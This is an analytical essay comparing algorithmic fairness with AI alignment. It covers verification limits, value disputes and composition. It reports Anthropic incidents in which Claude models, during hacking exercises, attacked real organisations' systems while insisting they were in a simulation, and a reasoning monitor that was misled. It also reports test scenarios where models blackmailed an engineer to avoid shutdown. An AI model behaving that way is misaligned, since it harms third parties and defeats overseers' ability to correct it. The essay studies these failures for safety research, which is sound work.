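Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, reaches a similar result by turning a logical formula into a policy that is safe only if the formula is true in every case. No known method can quickly check all such formulas, so none can quickly check all such policies. Yao extends the result to policies that may make a few errors, but only if the permitted error rate is below the smallest possible nonzero rate. With 40 yes-or-no inputs, all combinations equally likely, that smallest rate is about one in a trillion. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a tolerance of one in a billion, and adding more inputs widens the gap. Yet Yao claims that one in a billion is within the intractable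 range for any sufficiently complex system.

Three billion random tests without a failure would give 95 per cent confidence that the error rate was below one in a billion. Running that many tests is expensive but possible for some systems. The tests would not help much if an attacker, or the system itself, sought out the rare inputs that cause harm, a danger Yao rightly stresses. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) likewise argues that alignment research has to put bounds on the worst case, whereas most AI research improves the average. This is a good reason to want worst-case guarantees, but it does not show that they are impossible for a particular system.

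Yao also argues that safe machine learning is a logical contradiction, because teaching a rule by example would require examples that cover it completely. The premise is mistaken, since machine learning generalises from incomplete examples. Such generalisation often goes wrong, but failure is not logically inevitable.

The theorems about computation apply to methods that must handle every possible system. A programmer can still prove that a particular sorting program always puts a list in order, although Rice's theorem rules out a general method for deciding such questions about all programs. Developers could therefore try to design systems that are easy to verify, or limit the inputs a system accepts.

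The conflict between soundness, completeness and tractability resembles the one between criteria in the fairness theorems. But these three are desirable properties of a test, not rival accounts of what alignment is, and nobody objects to any of them on moral grounds. In the COMPAS case, the fairness criteria were easy to test, and people disagreed about which one mattered.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) try to work within the limits on verification through a programme called Guaranteed Safe AI. It would combine a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks the system against both. Großmann points out that any guarantee would hold only if the specification and the world model were good enough, which is a strong assumption in an open and changing environment.

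## Whether the fairness case carries over to alignment

Someone who compares algorithmic fairness with AI alignment may be making any of four claims:

1. Alignment researchers will turn from formal definitions to the study of institutions, as many fairness researchers did.
2. They ought to make that turn.
3. The history of fairness warns against relying on formal definitions of good behaviour.
4. The same history warns against abandoning them.

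Evidence for one of these claims may not support another. Researchers could turn to sociotechnical critique for bad reasons, such as fashion or funding, or fail to turn to it when they should. The two warnings are compatible, since a developer can use a definition as a test without treating it as the goal. The prediction rests on a doubtful premise, because fairness research split more than it turned, and the impossibility theorems probably did little to cause the change. The theorems about conflicting alignment criteria are therefore a poor guide to where alignment research will go.

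### Who draws the comparison

Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe (2021) link fairness to alignment most directly, calling fairness "just a precursor to a larger debate on value alignment" in *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness*. They reviewed 310 articles and found that technical researchers often assumed that mathematics can express a legal or moral idea without loss, that a method proven on old data will work in new settings, and that a system made of fair parts will be fair. They expect similar assumptions to fail for other values, and want researchers to treat alignment as a sociotechnical problem from the start.

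They also expect values and circumstances to change as people use a technology. Suppose a risk score counts low income against prisoners who apply for early release. A prisoner with a high score stays in prison longer, earns less afterwards, and is more likely to offend again and get another high score. A developer who checked the score only once, before it was put into use, would miss this loop.

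Dolata and colleagues draw the comparison with alignment in one paragraph of their conclusion and offer no alignment case to support it. Their review also records what researchers assumed but does not show that systems failed because of those assumptions. Their criticism of social critics is as useful as their criticism of technical researchers. They found that social critics tended to treat technical work as a black box, ignoring differences between methods that matter in practice, such as whether a method needs data on people's race. Narayanan made a similar complaint about the second wave of fairness research.

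Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *AI Development for the Public Interest*, compare three fields that each developed around a particular danger, which is extinction for AI safety, inequality for fair machine learning, and accidents for research on robots and vehicles that work among people. They apply the five abstraction traps to all three. They think AI safety researchers consider how a technology changes its surroundings, but only in "a narrowly formal manner". They also find the field's metaphors confused. For example, researchers can interpret the assistance game, in which a robot learns what a human wants, both as a way to design incentives and as a kind of user interface, and it is not obvious that the same mathematics suits both.

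The paper, like Selbst and colleagues, recommends that designers first ask whether to build anything. It also proposes training graduate students in something like a legal or medical clinic, where they would work at length with the people a system affects. This is sensible for systems already in use, but it is hard to see who the clients would be for a danger that nobody has yet experienced. The paper also offers little evidence about AI safety, since most of its examples of the traps come from self-driving cars, lending and data protection law.

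In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) treat fairness as part of alignment as well as a comparison for it. They describe biased algorithms as cases of "social value misalignment", in which a technology conflicts with what a society wants from it. But they also argue that AI systems raise questions that simpler technologies do not. People can ask whether an AI system is compassionate, meaning how it would act across many circumstances, and nobody asks this about a hammer. On this view, the analysis has to focus more on the qualities of the system itself. That conflicts with the argument that fairness is a property of institutions and not of algorithms, or at least with the idea that this argument applies unchanged to alignment.

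### Signs of a turn

Some alignment scholars already argue for institutions. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that alignment is a governance problem as well as an engineering one. He draws on the economics of delegation, in which a principal, such as an employer, relies on an agent whose actions it cannot fully observe. In this framework, misalignment can come from objectives, information, or a conflict about whose interests count.

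Predictive policing can involve all three. The software uses recorded arrests as a stand-in for crime, residents cannot see or correct the data, and the police have more influence over the system than the people they watch do. Fixing the data would not give residents a say. LaCroix concludes that the useful questions are whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up to achieve this.

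He presented this argument at FAccT, which has long welcomed social research, so it is weak evidence that alignment researchers elsewhere are changing direction. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of the mainstream. It started with 576 papers that cite four influential works on training AI systems from human feedback, and reviewed the 94 that discussed values more than in passing. Most of these did not define values and typically used preferences instead, such as which of two answers a person likes better.

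Smart and colleagues report a "pluralist turn", which they describe as a search for ways to accommodate people with different values. This is more like the relaxed fairness criteria that followed the impossibility theorems than the study of courts and employers. Their sample ends in 2024 and comes from papers that cite technical work, so it probably understates the amount of social research.

Much of alignment has moved in a different direction, from proofs about ideal agents to experiments on real systems. LaCroix notes that current work consists largely of training from human feedback, testing deployed models, and trying to interpret what happens inside them. If the fairness precedent holds, the field is more likely to split than to turn toward sociotechnical critique as a whole. Critics of alignment would gather at conferences like FAccT while engineers carried on elsewhere.

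### Contested targets

The argument for moving from formulas to institutions is strongest if people disagree about what the formula should be. Gabriel (2020) starts from this disagreement in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. He argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people can endorse despite their different moral beliefs, rather than to discover the true moral principles.

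Großmann divides the difficulty into three problems. People disagree about what the target should be, developers struggle to find out what people want and what an action will lead to, and the target changes over time. For example, people who use AI systems every day may become more willing to let them act independently. Developers would then be measuring the systems against standards the systems had helped create.

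Even a narrow target requires judgement. Großmann cites an early attempt to remove gender bias from the numerical representations of words that language software uses. The researchers removed the link between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female", because they considered the first a stereotype and the second a part of what "queen" means.

Asking the public doesn't necessarily help. Gabriel and Ghazavi discuss the Moral Machine experiment, which collected the views of millions of people on whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Participants clearly preferred saving more lives, but those in poorer countries tended to give more weight to people of higher status. Measuring that preference accurately would not by itself give a carmaker a good reason to build it into a car.

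The obvious objection is that some alignment targets are hardly contested. Almost everyone condemns an AI system that deceives its users or breaks into computers without permission. A developer can try to prevent both behaviors without first settling what justice requires.

People agreed at this level about fairness too. ProPublica and Northpointe both accepted that racial bias would be a serious fault in COMPAS, and disagreed only about what counted as bias. So the important question is whether people who agree that something is wrong also agree on how to measure it. For unauthorised intrusion they mostly do, because whether the owner gave permission is usually a matter of record.

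Honesty is harder to measure. In *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?*, Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024) point out that developers use several notions of honesty and often confuse it with truthfulness. They cite work in which training for honesty made models use more "unsure" language. A developer who counted such phrases might record an improvement even if the model had become no better at recognising its mistakes.

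Disagreement also returns when preventing a wrong has drawbacks. Suppose a chatbot gets 1,000 questions about computer security, 20 of them from attackers. A strict filter refuses 18 of the attackers and 200 other people, while a lenient one refuses 10 attackers and 20 others. People who all agree that attackers should get no help may still disagree about which filter to use. The same kind of choice, between false positives and false negatives, arises in court.

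Developers of one influential assistant avoided part of this choice by leaving it to the crowdworkers who rated its answers. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues report that these workers could interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Users had no way to know who had made the choice or on what grounds.

The comparison with fairness therefore works well for broad aims such as "human values" but is much weaker for a core of prohibitions. That core matters because it includes many of the acts that people worried about losing control of AI fear most. Work on preventing those acts can proceed while people still disagree about the rest.

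For the rest, a fair procedure may be more realistic than a shared theory of value. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Geoffrey Keeling (2025) criticize two popular targets for AI systems: following human intentions, and being helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that both give too little guidance when several parties have claims on what a system does, and that both lack the right kind of justification. In Großmann's account, they would instead align AI with principles that come out of a fair process. Levine, Franklin and colleagues, in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, likewise look to contractualism, which bases rules on what the people concerned could agree to.

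Großmann replies that this moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process. That is true, but the move may still be progress, because people who disagree about an outcome can sometimes agree on how to decide. Defendants in Broward County had no say in whether the sheriff's office should prioritize predictive parity or error rates, and such a process could have given them one.

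Amsterdam consulted benefit recipients about its welfare model, but went ahead with it when their council asked the city to stop. Similarly, a procedure for choosing an AI system's principles could be fair in design and still make no difference, unless the developer has to follow the result.

### The model and its surroundings

In Kentucky, the same risk scores led to different outcomes after the legislature changed the advice that came with them. If alignment failures also come mainly from the setting in which a model is used, developers who study the model are missing the main cause. Four security incidents involving Anthropic's Claude models provide a test of this.

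Anthropic disclosed three such incidents on July 30, 2026, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. In exercises that required them to break into a fictional computer and retrieve hidden text, the models instead gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic judged at the time that the incidents were closer to operational failures, and that Claude seemed to have believed the real targets were part of a simulation.

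Much was wrong with the test setup. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open. As is standard for such tests, the models ran without the usual safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. None of the prompts specified which systems the exercise covered.

In September 2026, Anthropic published a fuller assessment, which added a fourth incident and revised the first account. Anthropic faulted the models themselves for biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and for recklessness, a willingness to do harm in pursuit of the task. Researchers restarted the models from various points in the original runs and changed the evidence to see whether the models would behave differently.

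| Model | Conduct in the incident | Result of the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, despite clear signs that it was not | Stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
| Internal research model | Wrongly concluded that the internet was a replica, then realised its mistake and stopped | Usually continued the attack |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company but assumed that it was part of the exercise | Attacked much less often when clues showed that nobody had authorised it |

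Anthropic also showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, without the history of the task, and these copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. The model could therefore interpret the evidence correctly, at least when it had no task to finish.

Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environment had been isolated as intended. They also would not have happened with more careful models. When both conditions are necessary, there is little point in arguing over which was the real cause, but researchers can hold one fixed and vary the other. In Kentucky, the score stayed the same while its surroundings changed. Anthropic kept the surroundings fixed and changed the model in a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, while two newer models did so in about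 30 per cent.

These percentages may not carry over to the real world, because the newer models acted only after correctly stating that the situation was a simulation. But a 50-point difference in the same setting is hard to attribute to the setting. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another incident that supports this conclusion. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In that case, the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

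A critic could answer that the surroundings include much more than a network connection, such as the decision to run the tests without safeguards, the choice of partner and the failure to check the partner's work. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues draw on system safety, a branch of engineering that studies accidents in complex systems. Its main lesson is that design choices alone cannot make a model safe, because safety also depends on where people use it, whom it affects and what rules apply. Several of Anthropic's own remedies fit this lesson. The company set requirements for outside partners, hardened its test environments and added monitoring.

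But the model still matters, as one of the monitoring methods shows. Anthropic checked whether new software that reads a model's written reasoning after the event would have caught the incidents. It would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Unlike COMPAS, which could mislead a judge with a wrong score but could not argue for it, an AI agent can act on its surroundings, including the safeguards meant to restrain it. Selbst and colleagues' argument about fairness, that designers must look beyond the algorithm, therefore applies to alignment, but designers still need to examine the model too.

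Anthropic was assessing its own products, so some caution is warranted. But the company withdrew its July explanation, which was the more comfortable one for a developer. The evaluation group METR has an agreement to investigate independently.

### Aligned systems in a changing society

Großmann makes the most developed current argument that getting every AI system to meet an agreed specification for its conduct would not be enough. He describes three main ways in which systems that met it could still do harm.

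The first is feedback. If software sends police to the area with the most recorded crime, officers record more crime there, and the software sends them back. Großmann cites research showing that this cycle can keep escalating even when officers record crime accurately wherever they go. Two areas with the same crime rate could end up with very different amounts of policing.

Small changes can also have large effects. A group of hackers might give up on a target because it runs on unfamiliar software. An AI system could explain the software, interpret error messages and adapt old code for them. Each answer might be permissible on its own, but together they would make the attack possible. Many public bodies depend on writing taking effort. A planning office that can read 500 objections a month works well while each one takes an evening to write, but may stop working when each takes a few seconds.

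Finally, AI systems may behave worse together than alone. In one experiment that Großmann describes, pressure to conform led a population of AI agents to adopt the opposite of the position each held by default. In another, groups of models trained to follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, met business goals better than single models but did worse on ethical criteria.

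Großmann concludes that alignment "does not compose". A guarantee about each system does not carry over to a group of them, and a guarantee about the group does not carry over once it deals with people and institutions. Fairness critics made a similar argument about components and wholes, and Großmann cites Selbst and colleagues in support. The experiments are weaker than the logic because, as he acknowledges, none of them established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. They may show only that today's training does not keep agents aligned when they interact with other agents.

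Whether alignment is enough for safety also depends on how broadly people define alignment. Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2000. The invention would have looked harmless at the time. If transformers later did great damage, someone could call the system misaligned in retrospect. If every bad consequence counts as misalignment, a fully aligned system would be safe by definition, but nobody could check in advance whether a system was aligned. Developers can test for alignment in a narrower sense, such as staying within authorised actions, but a system that passes could still cause many harms.

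Fairness has the same structure. A score can be tested for calibration, but calibration is not enough for justice, which no test of a score can establish. This seems to describe the problem better than the claim that alignment or fairness is impossible.

Alignment still matters if Großmann is right, and he calls it "an important form of risk control". In each of the four Claude incidents, a single copy of a model acted alone, and better conduct by that model would have prevented the harm. Großmann mainly criticizes the belief that researchers can solve alignment once and for all and then safely resume development, a belief he finds in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's call for a halt. It is less clear that developers share this belief, since Anthropic describes alignment as one layer of defence among several.

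Großmann also objects that testing groups of agents as well as individual agents merely shifts the problem to another level. But testing an aircraft engine is still useful even though engineers also test the whole aircraft and regulators manage the traffic around it. The danger is that an organisation stops after the first check and advertises the result, as hiring software vendors have done with bias audits. To prevent this, he recommends continuously monitoring effects on society and keeping the people who deploy AI agents identifiable and accountable.

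### Passing the test

Fairness metrics often failed to achieve what people wanted. The hospital algorithm predicted costs accurately but overlooked sick patients, and some employers came to treat the 80 per cent hiring guideline as the goal. Alignment researchers have studied a similar failure under much more controlled conditions.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem that Anthropic had found in earlier models. In fictional dilemmas, the models sometimes acted very badly, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers first tried the obvious remedy of training Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the AI system behaved well. They then varied the training material and measured how often the model misbehaved in the original test. The amounts of training material below are in tokens, the short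 pieces of text that language models process.

| Training material | Amount | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with better ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

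The last two rows show equally good results on the test, but the two models differed in separate automated audits that covered other situations. Training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in those audits. Kutasov and colleagues write that such methods "reduce our ability to detect misalignment without substantially reducing misalignment in general". The model trained to give advice did better on the audits, even though its training material was much less like the test.

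Other broad training also helped in a different experiment, where documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI systems behaving admirably cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. The quality of the examples mattered a great deal. Without a step in which Claude rewrote each answer in the advice data to fit the constitution better, the model still misbehaved 19 per cent of the time.

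Amsterdam had the same problem when its correction worked on old welfare applications but failed on new ones. A defender of formal methods can reasonably say that measurement also exposed these failures. Audits showed that narrow training had not worked, just as a count of illnesses showed the fault in the hospital algorithm. The remedy was to add a second measure and to use training that did not aim directly at either one. This is a reason to keep formal tests.

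It also counts against trusting any particular set of tests. Anthropic's audits before release did not reveal misconduct as serious as that in the cybersecurity incidents. The company had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality, but it has since added one. If developers now train models on that exercise, it will become less informative, for the reason Kutasov and colleagues found. A sensible developer would keep some tests out of training and still expect to miss some problems.

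### What cheap proofs would change

AI systems can now write long mathematical proofs that other software checks line by line. This could help the formal approach, since a shortage of people who can prove things about complex software has been one of its main obstacles, but how much it helps depends on whether proof was the difficult part.

In algorithmic fairness, the difficulty of proof was rarely the main obstacle. Proving the impossibility theorems faster would not have helped Broward County decide which criterion to adopt. A machine-checked proof that the hospital algorithm forecast costs perfectly would have concerned the wrong quantity. When people dispute values or cannot state them precisely, most of the work remains even if proofs become easy. If a team needs 18 months to agree on a specification and two months to prove that a system meets it, eliminating the proof time shortens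 the project by a tenth.

As Großmann pointed out, Guaranteed Safe AI is limited by its dependence on a good specification and a good model of the world. Better provers improve neither, and the theorems about verification still apply to them.

Proofs that take little effort to produce could still make it easier to explore the consequences of a proposed specification, including conflicts between its parts. Fairness researchers worked out such conflicts one set of criteria at a time, sometimes years after institutions had begun to use the systems. A developer could look for them before building anything, and people affected by the system could then argue about a definition whose effects they could see.

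They would also help where the specification is easy. "No program in this test environment can send data to the outside internet" is much simpler to state than "the model acts with good judgement", and proving properties of that kind could have reduced the risk in the cybersecurity tests. But a proof would cover only the configuration that someone had described, and in these incidents the actual configuration differed from the intended one, so someone would still have had to check the real connections.

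So the first large benefits may come from using formal methods to secure a model's surroundings rather than to verify its values. That would be an odd outcome for the comparison with fairness, because formal methods would then address the wider system, which their critics said needed attention.

### Harms that nobody can correct

Fairness research developed as people discovered problems and corrected them. ProPublica published its investigation of COMPAS eight years after Broward County adopted the tool, and Meta changed its housing ads only after a legal settlement. Institutions were slow, but they survived their mistakes and could learn from them. The advice to rely on institutions makes the most sense under those conditions.

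Alignment researchers predict some harms that people could not correct afterwards. Gabriel and Ghazavi summarise the argument, mainly from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, and almost any goal gives it a reason to stay switched on and acquire resources. If such a system became powerful enough, people might lose the ability to correct it. Andrus and colleagues identify extinction as the danger that sets AI safety apart from the other fields they compare.

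Großmann points out that even a very low failure rate produces many failures in a system that people use millions of times. If each use has an independent one-in-a-million chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in the first million uses is 63 per cent. This may be acceptable when failures are reversible, since the developer can investigate and fix the fault, but an irreversible failure leaves no further chance to learn.

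There are three good objections to making too much of this difference. The first is that fairness cases also involved irreversible harm. A wrongly detained person cannot get back the months spent in jail, and no compensation fully repairs what the Dutch state did to the parents it falsely accused of fraud. But courts, journalists and governments were still able to prevent the next case after those harms, and they would not be after the feared loss of control over AI.

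Another objection is that the predictions rest on argument, since nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI. Someone who finds the argument weak will reasonably focus more on harms that are already happening. The Claude incidents do not settle whether the argument is weak, because Anthropic found recklessness but no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to avoid oversight.

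The incidents do show how much an institution that corrects errors afterwards depends on finding them. Anthropic had records of everything the model had done, and few institutions keep records that complete. It still did not find the fourth incident, which took place in January 2026, until August. Its first search had missed the relevant files. To be more certain, it then ran an automated scan of about 481 million records, 9.2 million of which needed a second look.

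Third, Großmann objects that people who say alignment is meant only to prevent catastrophes assume they can identify catastrophes in advance, whereas in a complex society small changes may build up in ways nobody foresees. He also worries that waiting for a solution to alignment will delay measures that societies need now, such as making institutions more resilient. His criticism is fair against a plan that consists only of waiting, but less persuasive against precautions before release, because harms that are hard to foresee can still be hard to reverse.

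Whether to build a system at all matters more when a mistake could be permanent. This is a reason to have institutions with the authority to delay or refuse a system before anyone uses it. Anthropic supports a coordinated and verifiable approach to pacing the development of the most advanced AI.

Unlike a court hearing a discrimination case, which can wait for outcomes, an institution with that authority has to say beforehand what evidence would allow a developer to proceed, such as a maximum rate of harmful actions in tests that the developer has not seen. Someone must define a harmful action, choose the tests and set the rate. Regulators could write little of such a rule without formal definitions.
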